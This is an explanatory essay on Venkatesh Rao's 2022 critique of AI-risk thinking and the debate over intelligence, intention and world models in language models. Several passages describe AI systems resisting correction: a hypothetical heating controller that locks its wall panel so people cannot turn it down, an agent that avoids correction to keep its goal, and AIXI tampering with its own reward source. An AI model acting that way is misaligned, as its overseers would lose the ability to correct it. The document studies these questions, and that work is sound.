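# Venkatesh Rao's "Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism" and its critique of AI-risk thinking

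## The essay, its author and the outline of its argument

*Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* is an essay that the blogger Venkatesh Rao sent to his newsletter subscribers in August 2022. In it, he attacks the fear that artificial intelligence could so far surpass human intelligence that it escapes human control and perhaps destroys humanity. He calls this fear "not even wrong", a physicists' phrase for an idea too vague to be false. He argues that people who hold it take words for human qualities that nobody has defined properly, such as intelligence and intention, put "super" in front of them, and then worry about the result. He calls this habit hyperanthropomorphic projection. Much of the dispute that followed is about whether a machine needs anything like a mind to be dangerous in a new way.

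### Rao and the rationalists

Rao ran the blog Ribbonfarm from 2007 to 2024, and he and a rotating cast of guests wrote 1,133 posts for it. He has also written a newsletter since 2015, which was called Ribbonfarm Studio in 2022 and which he renamed Contraptions in October 2024. His oldest subject is time. His book *Tempo* (2011) grew out of postdoctoral research. In *State of the Studio 2022*, Rao (2022) half-seriously described all his other newsletter projects as ways of putting off its sequel. His interest in time also appears in what he proposes to think about instead of superintelligence.

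Rao is arguing mostly with members of the rationalist community, a network of bloggers and readers who try to reason better, often using probability. Many of them regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Their main website is LessWrong. The community overlaps with effective altruism (EA), a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good and then do it.

In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026) looks back on nearly twenty years of contact with the rationalists. Their first blog, Overcoming Bias, started at about the same time as his own, Ribbonfarm. The two readerships overlapped, some rationalists wrote guest posts for him, and several became friends. In 2014 Scott Alexander, the community's best-known blogger, drew a map of the blogosphere and put Ribbonfarm in a corner labeled "postrationalist". That corner got a reputation as the place people went once they had outgrown rationalism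 or become curious about things outside it. Rao calls these acquaintances "friends with footnotes". He likes them and rates their integrity at least as high as his own, but he rejects their foundational ideas and has never felt obliged to argue about them. He suspects they see him as a harmless, avuncular clown. He used to find them just as easy to ignore, but by 2026 he thought they had become too powerful for that.

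This recollection dates from four years after the essay, when Rao was telling readers to assume that AI had some part in every post. It makes the quarrel sound gentler than it was. He remembers little more than friendly trolling, but the 2022 essay puts fear of AI on a par with fear of ghosts and hell.

### August 2022

Rao published the essay between August 6 and August 21, 2022. His *Sitemap* for 2022 lists it two issues after *August 2022 Core Dump* (2022), which he dated August 6, and a reader linked to it on LessWrong, under the title *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* (2022), on August 21. Rao was sending out roughly an issue a week, so the later part of that window is more likely. The web version now places the essay in a series on "Mediocre Computing", but that label seems to be a later addition. In the sitemap, the series begins some months after the essay, and Rao explains in *Mediocre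 Computing* that he "retconned" a number of older pieces into it.

Rao's examples of the AI of the day are OpenAI's GPT-3 and DALL-E 2. GPT-3 is a language model, a neural network first trained to predict text, and it could continue almost any passage a user gave it. DALL-E 2 produced pictures from written descriptions. Neither learned anything from one request to the next, and one participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* described the AI systems of the time as "basically stateless functions". ChatGPT came out at the end of November, three months after the essay. The most striking case of superhuman performance that Rao discusses is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

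The worry he was attacking goes roughly as follows. Engineers train a modern AI system until its behavior scores well, rather than writing out its goals line by line, so what it ends up pursuing may differ somewhat from what they wanted. In a weak system, that is a bug they can fix. But a system much better than people at planning, persuading and inventing might work out that a correction would keep it from reaching its goal, and act to prevent the correction. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine that, without malice, turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. Researchers use the term alignment for getting an AI system to pursue the aims its designers or users intend, and the worried think this problem has to be solved before such a capable system exists. The topic appeared in research papers as well as on internet forums. The AI links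 in the *August 2022 Gwern.net newsletter with links on TODO* (2022), by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, open with two papers on alignment research, both from that year.

### Time instead of intelligence

Rao had been working toward the essay for more than a year. On May 11, 2021, he published *Superhistory, Not Superintelligence*, which offers another way to think about what AI systems do (Rao, 2021, *Superhistory Redux*, gives the date). He starts from a lesson he takes from a 2009 Google paper: simple algorithms with a lot of data beat complicated algorithms with less. Machine learning applies this lesson in two stages. Training uses a great deal of computing power to digest an enormous quantity of recorded data into a compact model. Using the finished model takes little computing power, often little enough for a phone. The experience therefore accumulates in a data center, but one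 person can draw on it at a human scale. Rao suggests calling this "Artificial Time", something that people attach to their own minds.

His main example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who took the world title from Viswanathan Anand in 2013. Carlsen was 21 years younger, but he had grown up practicing against strong chess programs and had absorbed far more play than any human teacher could pass on. In that sense, Rao says, he was the older player, perhaps 200 years old. Rao, who was 46, imagined that a good writing assistant would let him write like a man of 1,046. He admits that he made these numbers up for effect. His serious point is that a person can pass on only conclusions, limited by what one mind can hold and say, while a fleet of self-driving cars can pool the raw record of every mile. On this view, a powerful AI system is something like a very old library that people can consult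 instantly to become more capable, rather than a rival.

Rao acknowledges that this is also a "super" model by the standards of the 2022 essay. He defends it by arguing that time is not a human trait, but grants that it may be a different kind of nonsense. The two pieces are also in some tension. In 2021 he treated GPT-3's training text as equivalent to a thousand years of reading and credited language models with understanding it, whereas in 2022 he called the scraped internet a junk-heap that is not about anything. The two views are compatible if the stored experience gains meaning only when a person uses it, but he does not spell that out.

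A month after *Superhistory*, on June 15, 2021, Rao posted a Twitter thread against singularitarianism, the belief that machine intelligence will soon surpass human intelligence and transform or end history. In the thread, *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, Rao (2021) states flatly that there is no AI alignment problem. He says that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning a machine as broadly capable as a person, is not a well-posed concept, and that he doesn't think humans are general intelligences either. Generality does have a precise meaning in computer science, where a universal Turing machine can carry out any computation that any other machine can. Rao complains that people borrow the respectability of that notion for "general intelligence", which has no such definition. He says that expecting ever better AI programs to add up to AGI is like expecting ever better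 airplanes to turn into a time machine.

The rest of the thread is about the believers. Rao thinks clever people overestimate how much cleverness matters, so the successful imagine a god made in their own image and then worry that machines will become it before they do. This criticism may be fair, but it has no bearing on whether the worry is correct, and the 2022 essay mostly leaves it out. The thread already contains two of the essay's claims, namely that the central concept is ill-posed and that the practical problems need only ordinary risk management. It has no argument connecting them, but Rao later found one in the philosophy of mind.

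### Two borrowed ideas

Rao takes the idea of philosophical nonsense from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A sentence can be grammatical and easy to read and still mean nothing, like "water is triangular". Rao thinks most talk of machine sentience is nonsense of this kind, and that its readability hides this. He calls the words at fault pseudo-traits and lists five, "sentience", "consciousness", "intentionality", "self-awareness" and "general intelligence". He accepts that they refer to something real, but thinks they do so too vaguely to reason with, as old sea charts marked real waters with dragons. A sailor who packs an enchanted spear for the dragons may find it useful against a shark, but only by luck, and the enchantment does nothing. Rao thinks careful use of these words is possible, and he names the philosophers Ned Block, on consciousness, and Michael Bratman, on intention, as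 people who manage it, rather like alchemists who did real chemistry in a bad vocabulary.

The other idea comes from Thomas Nagel's article *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* Nagel asks what being a bat is like for the bat, not how a person would feel hanging upside down in a cave. If there is an answer, even one that no human could know, then the bat has experience, while a stone presumably has none. Rao abbreviates "something it is like to be" to SIILTBness, and assumes that every animal at least as complex as a salamander has it. He admits that his definition is idiosyncratic. For him, having experience is what all five pseudo-traits are collectively meant to point to, and it entails that the experience is coherent. This is much more than Nagel's phrase contains. On the ordinary reading of Nagel, a creature whose experience was a meaningless jumble would still have SIILTBness, but by Rao's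 definition it would not. This difference matters when he turns to language models.

### The argument in outline

With these pieces in place, the argument of Rao's essay runs in five steps:

1. The traits that people fear in a future AI, such as general intelligence and intention, are pseudo-traits. Nobody has defined them well enough to extrapolate them.
2. Only an entity that has experience can give these words a definite meaning. Without one, there is nothing for the intelligence or the intention to belong to.
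3. A "super" trait therefore needs such an entity first. One has to establish that the machine has experience, and only then ask whether that experience puts it in closer touch with reality than humans are. Discussions of AI risk skip straight to the later question.
4. Systems trained on text and pictures from the internet are not such entities. They lack what Rao calls worldlike experience, meaning experience structured enough by a real world to let a learner separate itself from its surroundings.
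5. What remains is normal engineering risk, the kind that established methods of testing, regulation and repair can handle.

Rao regards two further properties, situatedness and embodiment, as partly sufficient for experience to arise. Situatedness means having a particular place in space and time and a boundary with the rest of the world. Embodiment means being made of matter that the system has reason to protect or maintain. A robot could have both. Rao even allows that there may have been something it was like to be AlphaGo Zero, within its tiny world of Go. So his argument does not rule out a dangerous AI in principle. Someone could raise a machine on rich sensory data, scale it up, and face a real alignment problem. Rao thinks this is about as likely as discovering that ghosts are real, but he gives almost no reasons for that estimate.

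Besides the five steps, the conclusion requires the premise that an AI can be dangerous in a new way only if it has one of these traits in the full sense, which requires experience. Rao asserts this when he calls a coherent "super" entity a precondition for any fear unique to AI. He treats the premise as nearly obvious, but it is the one that most of his critics deny.

Rao concedes more than the essay's tone suggests. For the sake of argument he grants Strong AI, the view that the right kind of computation is enough for a mind, although he does not believe it. He therefore cannot argue that silicon is the wrong material, and his case against GPT-3 has to rest on what the system learned from. He also accepts a long list of "normal" dangers: drones that kill more efficiently than missiles, misread X-rays, a faulty software update that disables whole fleets of Teslas, and trading algorithms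 that lose billions. "Normal" refers to how people can manage a risk, not to its size, since the list also includes nuclear weapons that "can end the world."

Rao limits his critique to informal talk, which he guesses makes up "about 90% of the popular discourse around AI". He doesn't name or quote any writer who holds the fear, so a reader can't easily check whether anyone in particular reasons the way he describes. He also goes beyond this limit in the closing paragraphs, where he concludes that there are no good reasons to fear AI in any exotic way, since that conclusion covers the careful ten percent as well.

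### Where readers discussed it

The LessWrong post linking to *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* had a one-line description and no endorsement, and it drew 17 comments. One reader gave up partway through the essay because it seemed to be about consciousness, which that reader thought had very little to do with the fears people on the site actually describe. Steven Byrnes, who admitted he had skimmed the essay, replied at more length. He supposed for the sake of argument that only an AI with a robot body could become a powerful agent, and answered that people would then build one sooner or later. Only paying subscribers could comment on Rao's newsletter, so another reader copied Byrnes's questions there, and Rao answered them. One participant wrote a point-by-point response as a separate LessWrong post, reasoning that Rao had a wide following among technology commentators and that policymakers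 might be reading him.

A few days later, someone posted the essay to the EA Forum, effective altruism's discussion site, with a note that it deserved a serious response but probably would not get one from either community. A commenter recommended the LessWrong discussion, but another participant objected that the comments there declared the core argument invalid without engaging with it. The first commenter replied that people can engage with an argument without conceding it, and that a sufficiently powerful search process would be dangerous even if there were nothing it is like to be one.

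## Does "general intelligence" mean anything without experience?

The dispute over Rao's first claim is about both machines and the words used to describe them. Rao holds that "intelligence" and "intention" have no definite meaning unless they describe an entity with experience. His critics reply that they use these words for things a machine does, which an observer can check without knowing whether the machine feels anything.

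### Two conditions and eight steps

Rao argues that fear of AI is coherent only if the machine has experience and that experience is enhanced in some way, which he calls "hyperness". To show how easily people go wrong when they argue about hyperness alone, he invents a scale of sentience on which a rock scores 0, a person 1 and GPT-3 0.8. Adding processors might raise GPT-3's score to 1, then to 100, and eventually to the level of a god. The story is easy to follow, but nobody can say what the scale measures.

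Rao thinks people do much the same with intelligence, only less obviously. Thinking two moves ahead in a game is part of what we call intelligence, so a program that thinks 30 moves ahead seems to have more of it, and people take AlphaGo Zero as proof that "superintelligence" makes sense. Counting moves works in Go because the board is the whole world of the game, with no gap between the map and the territory, but the count means little outside such a closed world. Rao gives the example of a printed bus schedule, which "arguably thinks 1000 moves ahead" and by that standard is smarter than anyone who can't memorize it.

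The best part of Rao's case doesn't depend on experience. A cheap chip does arithmetic better than any person, and one can call that simple intelligence. To get from there to general intelligence, one still has to show that arithmetic, Go and running a company all draw on a single quantity, and that this quantity keeps growing as scores on separate tasks go up.

Rao then reconstructs how he suspects people come to fear AI:

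1. Experience is what gives words like "intelligence" something to refer to.
2. The fearful skip over experience and go straight to particular traits, such as intelligence.
3. They extrapolate a trait from a measurable component, such as moves ahead or the size of a model.
4. They rebuild the trait from the number, so that twice as many moves ahead becomes twice as intelligent.
5. They assume that other traits, such as sentience, are growing in parallel.
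6. They quietly put experience back in, by treating the bundle of extrapolated traits as an entity and naming it "AGI" or "superintelligence".
7. They predict how this entity will behave from the super-traits they have given it.
8. They conclude that it is a unique threat, and that it needs a special remedy called alignment.

The first step on the list is Rao's own thesis, so someone who rejects it can leave experience out without skipping anything. The other seven are his diagnosis of how other people "unconsciously" think. The LessWrong user ukc10014, who wrote the point-by-point response to the essay, looked for such steps in two detailed accounts of AI risk from 2022, by Ajeya Cotra and Richard Ngo. Cotra and Ngo both start from what training rewards and ask what behavior those rewards would produce in a more capable system. ukc10014 found no appeal to sentience in either account, and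 no trait that the writer had simply scaled up. Two texts are a small sample, and these are careful ones, so Rao may still be right about the popular talk he was mainly attacking.

### The Salamander of Theseus

Rao does not want to win by declaring that machines can't have experience. He uses a thought experiment to argue that they might. Imagine a surgeon who replaces the neurons of a living salamander one at a time with silicon circuits that do the same job, until the whole brain is silicon. Call the result robot A. An engineer also builds robot B, with the same kind of silicon brain, all at once. The two behave alike. Rao sees four possible outcomes:

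1. The surgeon has slowly killed the salamander, and neither robot has experience.
2. Robot A has experience, and its twin B has none.
3. Robot B has experience, and the salamander comes to know fully what being B is like.
4. Experience emerges in A during the replacement, and the salamander comes to know what being A is like, while B has none.

In philosophy, a zombie is a creature that behaves like a conscious one but has no experience, so B is a zombie in every outcome except the third. Rao finds none of the four outcomes satisfactory or obviously true. He can't think of a good reason why experience must vanish during the operation or why it must survive, so he leaves open the possibility that a computer could have it. He chose a salamander because he thinks experience has little to do with how intelligent an animal is.

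The thought experiment causes trouble for Rao's larger argument, which depends on experience making a difference to danger. Robots A and B may differ in experience, but they behave alike by design, so if A would bite, B would too. Someone deciding whether to put a hand in the tank needs to know how the robots behave, and finding out that B is a zombie wouldn't help.

Rao could reply that perhaps B behaves well only because its wiring came from an animal that had learned to live in a real world, and that a machine built from scratch would fail without experience of its own. Steven Byrnes, trying to work out why the essay discussed consciousness, guessed with low confidence that Rao meant something like this, that an agent needs experience to be effective. On this reading, Rao is predicting which machines will work, which is different from claiming that a word is meaningless. The essay's conclusion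 about danger depends on that prediction, but the essay mostly argues for the claim about meaning.

### Intelligence as efficient search

One commenter on Rao's newsletter told him that alignment researchers could describe their problem in any amount of detail without using the word "intelligence". Another reader reasonably asked to see this done without substituting an even bigger undefined abstraction.

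Pablo Villalobos makes the most direct attempt to meet this challenge, in the EA Forum listing *All of Pablo Villalobos's Comments + Replies*. He defines intelligence as efficiency at search, measured by how much evidence a system needs to find its target. Suppose that exactly one of 2<sup>20</sup> (1,048,576) possible designs for a machine part will work. Someone who tests them blindly will need about half a million trials on average, and may need about a million. Someone who can ask questions that each rule out half of the remaining designs needs only 20 questions. With 2<sup>30</sup> designs, the blind searcher needs about a thousand times as many trials, while the questioner needs ten more questions.

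The 20 questions take little effort only for a searcher who knows which ones to ask. To discard half a million designs at once, the searcher has to know something they have in common, for instance that any part thinner than a certain width will snap. The definition therefore counts knowledge of the subject as part of intelligence, as most people would. It also makes intelligence relative to a set of options and a target, so a program may be excellent at searching chess positions and very bad at finding a lost dog.

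To show how search could be dangerous even if the computer doing it experiences nothing, Villalobos imagines one that runs through possible industrial robots by brute force, simulates what each would do to the world, and picks the one whose effects come closest to a target. If the search were thorough enough, the winning design would be extremely good at reaching the target and at persuading people to build it. He supposes 10<sup>100,000</sup> arithmetical operations, which no real computer could perform. He thinks intelligence matters to the danger because it makes the search short enough to carry out.

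Villalobos's other example is evolution, which has no mind or plan but keeps producing new viruses. Viruses show that something without experience can kill a great many people. But they don't quite support his argument, because Rao already accepts disease as an ordinary danger and denies only that AI brings a new kind of danger. The robot search is more relevant, but it assumes a simulator that correctly predicts what a machine will do in the world, which is where Rao would expect a real system to fail. Villalobos also grants that his version of the worry is unusually stark and that other versions do rely on something like agency.

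A LessWrong reader pointed out that if roadworks divert the buses on Monday, Rao's bus schedule will be wrong and can't correct itself. This explains what the schedule lacks without mentioning experience. It holds answers that somebody worked out earlier, while a planner can work out new ones when the road closes. Rao could reply that he never thought the schedule was intelligent and brought it in to make fun of counting moves, but the reader's explanation would still stand. The same reader suggested that people fear problem solving combined with a fixed goal, and that "problem solving" is a better name for this ability than "intelligence".

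### A formula for general intelligence

Search efficiency still leaves "general" undefined. The best-known attempt to define it mathematically is by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which came out 15 years before Rao's essay. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and write it as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

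Here $\pi$ is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything observed so far. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate and whose total reward is at most 1, and $\mu$ is one of them. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates $\mu$, so the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit. The sum $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's intelligence. An agent scores well by doing well in many environments, and simple ones count for more.

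In a toy case with only two environments, one takes a 3-bit program and so has a weight of 1/8, and the other takes 5 bits and has a weight of 1/32. An agent that earns 0.8 in the simpler environment and 0.4 in the other scores 0.1 + 0.0125 = 0.1125. An agent with the rewards reversed scores 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.075, so it is less intelligent by this measure.

The formula doesn't refer to experience. It can also score the bus schedule, which gives the same output whatever happens and so earns a reward only where that output happens to be right. One LessWrong commenter made a related argument using AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent with the highest possible score. They asked whether Rao would accept that AIXI, given unlimited computing power, would do very well at every task, including tampering with the source of its own rewards.

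The formula is close to useless for measurement, though. No program can compute $K(\mu)$ for every environment, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. The length of a program also depends on which universal computer one chooses as the reference. In the toy case, a reference machine that swapped the two program lengths would also swap the two agents' scores, reversing their ranking. The full formula has the same problem. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that a suitable choice of machine can move an agent's score almost anywhere in the possible range, and concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

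Rao is wrong if he means that general intelligence can't be clearly defined without reference to experience. His argument against extrapolation is stronger, because nobody can plot this quantity on a graph and extend the line.

People who write about AI risk mostly use less formal definitions. Rob Bensinger, in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, gives examples of the abilities he has in mind, such as performing open-heart surgery reliably in an ordinary, messy operating room, or matching smart human scientists across all the work of a hard science. He allows that a narrow system might do such things in principle, but expects people to build general reasoners first. Ngo similarly defines AGI as an agent that uses skills such as reasoning, memory and planning to match people on a wide range of cognitive tasks, including running a company. These definitions leave borderline cases unclear,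 but they include abilities that can be tested, such as whether a machine can do the surgery in a hospital.

Some arguments for AI risk assume even less. Alex Flint's *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* bases its case for concern on how quickly new technology has increased human power in the past, without relying on agency or goals. This avoids Rao's objection completely. It is also closer to the sort of danger he already accepts, since the power belongs to people.

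### The thermostat

Rao's own thermostat example is the best reason to doubt that "intention" needs experience. He writes that when he sets his thermostat to 68°F, he is "aligning" the intentions of a very simple intelligence to his own, and the alignment problem is solved. He is partly joking, but he also means that a controller tracking a set temperature has a kind of intentionality simple enough not to be nonsense. Since he doesn't suppose that there is anything it is like to be a thermostat, he accepts one sense of "intention" that needs no experience, in which a device intends a result if it acts to bring the result about and corrects for disturbances.

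There seems to be no reason for this modest sense of "intention" to stop applying as the device improves. Suppose a building's controller can plan a day ahead, using a weather forecast and a record of what the occupants usually do. It ranks plans by the expected number of hours at 68°F. There is an even chance that someone will turn the heating down for eight hours. If the controller leaves the wall panel unlocked, it can expect 24 − 4 = 20 hours at the target temperature. If it locks the panel, it can expect 24, so it locks the panel. The designers wanted people to be comfortable, but they built a machine that resists correction, even though nobody gave it a wish for power or feelings about being overruled. This is a simple example of the alignment worry, and the controller has an "intention" in the same sense as the simpler device.

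Rao responds by accusing his opponents of a motte-and-bailey maneuver, in which a person makes a bold claim, retreats to a safer one when challenged, and returns to the bold one once the challenge has passed. Here the safe claim is about thermostats, and the bold one is about a godlike mind pursuing goals too complex for people to grasp. This is a good objection to anyone who explains "wants" by pointing to a thermostat and then credits a machine with hatred or cunning, which that explanation doesn't cover. It doesn't apply to someone who uses the word in the same modest sense for even the most capable machines, as the heating example does.

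Rao could have made a stronger objection, which is that people have to guess a trained neural network's goal from its behavior, whereas they can read a thermostat's target off the dial. Several different goals may fit the same behavior, and a large network may not have a single goal. Ngo tries to deal with this by treating a goal as a representation, inside the network, of outcomes that have gone along with high reward across many tasks. As ukc10014 notes, researchers have matched particular neurons in game-playing networks to outcomes such as capturing the other side's flag. That gives "goal" something definite to refer to, though so far the examples come from games, the same closed worlds that Rao warns against generalizing from.

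Rao also says in passing that optimization theory, the mathematics of choosing the best option by some measure, is a nonsensical way to describe beings that have experience, but he defers the argument. Even if he is right, that would not rule out danger from a machine without experience, which on his own view optimization theory might describe well.

### Loose words and measured behavior

In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Lujain Ibrahim and Myra Cheng (2025) analyzed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic terms were common in work on language models and becoming more so. They also identified five assumptions behind the terms that may narrow what researchers try, including that a language model has to reason in ordinary language and that tests designed for people are a good way to evaluate it. This suggests that Rao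 should not have limited his complaint to popular talk. But Ibrahim and Cheng think the terms are often useful, and they recommend exploring alternatives alongside them. Counting the terms also can't show whether the people using them are confused.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, makes a complaint even closer to Rao's. He wrote on the EA Forum that AI safety has adopted an "unconditional anthropomorphism that approaches dogma", meaning the unexamined assumption that any sufficiently capable problem-solving system will resemble an animal-like entity. He extends this to the rational agent of economics and AI theory, which began as an idealized model of a human being. The criticism also applies to the Legg-Hutter formula, which measures how well a single agent collects rewards. But Drexler's conclusion is milder than Rao's. He thinks the field has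 mistaken possibilities for inevitabilities and neglected other ways of organizing intelligence that could be safer. If an agent-like AI is one possibility among many, the idea makes sense and people can reasonably ask how dangerous it would be.

On the other side, researchers now measure the behavior that worries them without deciding what the machine experiences. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic placed older Claude models in fictional dilemmas, recorded how often they misbehaved, and compared different kinds of training. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas cut its misbehavior on the test to about zero, although giving advice is a very different task from facing the dilemma itself. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly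 on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

None of this needs a theory of consciousness. "Misbehavior" here means doing certain things in certain situations, and the researchers could count how often a model did them. The direct training result also gives "alignment" a meaning beyond a good test score, because a model could pass the test and do no better elsewhere. Rao could point out that the dilemmas were fictional, that the models were far from godlike, and that engineers normally find faults and train them away. That argument would concern how serious the problem is and whether ordinary methods can handle it, and he could not make it while also holding that the problem is meaningless.

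## Can a system trained on text learn about the world and act in it?

Rao thinks a learner can get a self, and with it anything worth calling intention, only from experience structured by a real world. He thinks no amount of text scraped from the internet is enough. Researchers can test part of this claim, because he lists things he believes a system trained on the internet cannot learn, including space.

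### How a child finds its own edges

Rao starts with the infant, whose first experience the psychologist William James called a "blooming, buzzing confusion". In Rao's account, the child divides this confusion into an I and everything else, sorts its perceptions between the two, builds maps of both, and comes to recognize other minds outside itself. These distinctions and maps structure the child's experience and aren't beliefs it could state. Rao thinks the self falls apart without them. He cites no research on child development and admits that his only example is himself.

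He thinks children manage this because the world really divides that way. His example is distance. Children explore nearby things in three dimensions with their hands and mouths. They can only look at things farther away, but the view changes predictably as they move. Clouds and distant mountains have just a trace of depth. Nobody directly senses anything between about 1,000 and 10,000 kilometers away, and the sky looks flat from the Moon outward. A brain that models all this as space can summarize an enormous amount of sensation with little effort. It also finds that the richest sensations come from one small region, its own body.

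Situatedness and embodiment would give a robot some of the same advantages. It would have a point of view that shifts when it moves, and parts it has reason to protect. Rao offers a rough test for each. A robot is situated if a person could take over its senses through a virtual-reality headset, and embodied if damage to it could register in that person's brain, for instance as pain. These tests are weaker than he needs, because a toy car with a camera passes the first. They also concern what being the robot would be like for a person, and Rao himself, following Nagel, says that is the wrong question. His account still contains a plausible idea about learning, which is that a system can tell itself apart from its surroundings more easily if it acts and sees what its actions change.

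Rao doesn't insist on a robot body, so he can grant that AlphaGo Zero had a thin worldlike experience. The program had no body or location, but it had a small, orderly world in which every move had consequences. He thinks structured sensory data might give another system this kind of experience on a larger scale.

### What the internet is about

Rao thinks a system can't learn about the world from internet data because the data "isn't about anything" in the way that an infant's visual field is about the world. He calls it a random junk-heap of recorded sensations, mixed with sentences by people the system has not yet learned to model. A system trained on it might have something like a surreal dream. It could pick up a sense of time from the order of its training data, but it would have "no space, distance, relative arrangement", bodily boundary or physics. He grants that such a system might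 be dangerous, but only in the way a psychotic person with a brick is. He thinks a system needs a compact model of a world to act effectively, and that the junk-heap doesn't contain one.

But the people who wrote the text lived in a world with distances. Suppose three unrelated web pages mention that, in a straight line, Paris is about 390 km from Lyon, Lyon is about 280 km from Marseille, and Paris is about 660 km from Marseille. Since 390 + 280 = 670, barely more than 660, Lyon must lie almost directly between the other two. Enough facts like these determine a map of the cities, apart from rotating the whole map or flipping it into its mirror image, even though none of the pages contains the map.

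Text can reveal where towns are without mentioning distances, because writers tend to name neighboring towns together. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, cite earlier work that used simple statistics about which names appear together to recover the rough relative positions of a few hundred well-known cities, although the correlations were fairly weak. One of the studies they cite recovered the layout of Middle-earth from the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. This supports Rao a little, since a learner that can map a fictional place is not necessarily in touch with real ones. But it also shows that text can carry information about spatial arrangement, which Rao denied.

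### Looking for a map inside a language model

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for such a map in Llama-2, a family of language models Meta released in 2023. Meta trained them on text alone, so they are a cleaner test of Rao's claim than newer models that also learn from pictures. The researchers gave the models the names of 39,585 places around the world, plus 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City.

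As a language model processes a name, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. There are 4,096 of them per layer in the smallest Llama-2 and 8,192 in the largest. A linear probe is a formula that tries to read a fact off these numbers using only multiplication and addition. To estimate latitude, it multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The researchers chose the weights that minimize

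$$\|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2$$

Here $A$ contains the activations, with one row for each place. $W$ contains the weights, and $Y$ contains the true latitudes and longitudes. The first term is the total squared error. The second penalizes large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorize its examples, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The researchers then tested the probe on places they had not used to fit it.

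They scored the probes by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average location. The largest Llama-2 scored 0.911 for the world, 0.864 for the United States and 0.359 for New York. The smallest scored 0.881, 0.799 and 0.219. A more flexible probe did hardly any better, which suggests that the models store location in a simple form. The largest model also scored 0.885 for the release dates of songs, films and books. It learned these real-world dates from the content of the text, whereas the only time Rao allowed was the order of the training data.

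But a probe could score well even if the model stored only each place's country, because the probe could learn where the countries are and put every French village in the middle of France. So Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time, fitted the probe on the rest, and tested it on the missing country's places. They measured the error for each place as the share of all places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164, which is still far from random. For New York, with a borough left out, it rose from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not much better than guessing.

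The probe tended to get a missing region's relative position right and its absolute position wrong, as one might expect if the model had built its map from relations between places. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the geography is in the model itself, and they accept that a finer hierarchy of regions could also explain it. They have more direct evidence that a model uses its representation of dates. Fixing a single neuron in the smallest Llama-2 at different values changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film or book came out.

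*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) returned to the same model and data with a method that doesn't assume the model represents places in degrees or dates in years. The method searches for any smooth function of location or date that a linear formula can recover from the activations. It found structure for both space and time, using 17,381 places in the mainland United States and 29,503 creative works. This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's suspicion that the model has its own coordinate system, which the probe has to convert into ours.

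Rao was therefore wrong to say that a system can't learn spatial arrangement from the internet. The rest of his list remains open, because a system can store coordinates without having a model of how things move or what happens when someone pushes them. Gurnee and Tegmark only conjecture that Llama-2 has such a model.

### Good predictions from a bad map

The best evidence on Rao's side comes from models that predict well but represent poorly what they are predicting. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models nearly always proposed possible turns, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from those turns included streets that could not exist. When about 1 percent of streets were closed, the success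 rate of a model trained on the shortest routes fell from nearly 100 percent to about two-thirds.

A LessWrong reader found this weakness in Rao's bus schedule, which can't cope with roadworks. A model trained on random wandering handled detours better, perhaps because its training data covered more of what can happen on a street. So the fault may lie in narrow training data rather than in learning from strings of symbols as such.

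In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with planets. Their model learned to predict simulated orbits accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, but the forces didn't follow Newton's law of gravity, and the law that best described them changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The model seems to have learned shortcuts that work for orbits and little else.

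These results show that accurate prediction doesn't prove that a model has a coherent map. They don't show that large language models have incoherent maps, because neither of these models was a language model and both learned from much narrower material than the internet. A successful probe doesn't prove that a map is coherent either, since a formula could recover the right coordinates from a model that would still fail to navigate after a detour.

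### Robots, flowers and webcams

Steven Byrnes didn't think much depended on whether Rao was right about text. He thought the essay followed a familiar pattern, in which a writer argues that today's method won't lead to powerful AI, concludes that worrying is silly, and then describes another method that would. Byrnes was sure that people would build robots if powerful AI required them, so he asked whether Rao thought that nobody would ever build such a machine, that it wouldn't want to crush humanity, or that it wouldn't be able to.

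Byrnes rejected all three, arguing that "never" is a very long time and that nobody has solved alignment. He also expected that people would eventually run the equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann's brain at 100 times the speed and in as many copies as they liked. Needing a body wouldn't prevent this copying, because an AI that had learned in a robot could keep running in a simulated one. Rao's answer relied more on the limits of computation than on the need for a body.

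Byrnes's reply counts against Rao's conclusion because Rao himself describes how to build the machine. But the reply shifts the worry from language models, which companies were already building, to robots they might build one day. If Rao were right about text, people would have more time and some warning, because they could watch for machines that learn as children do.

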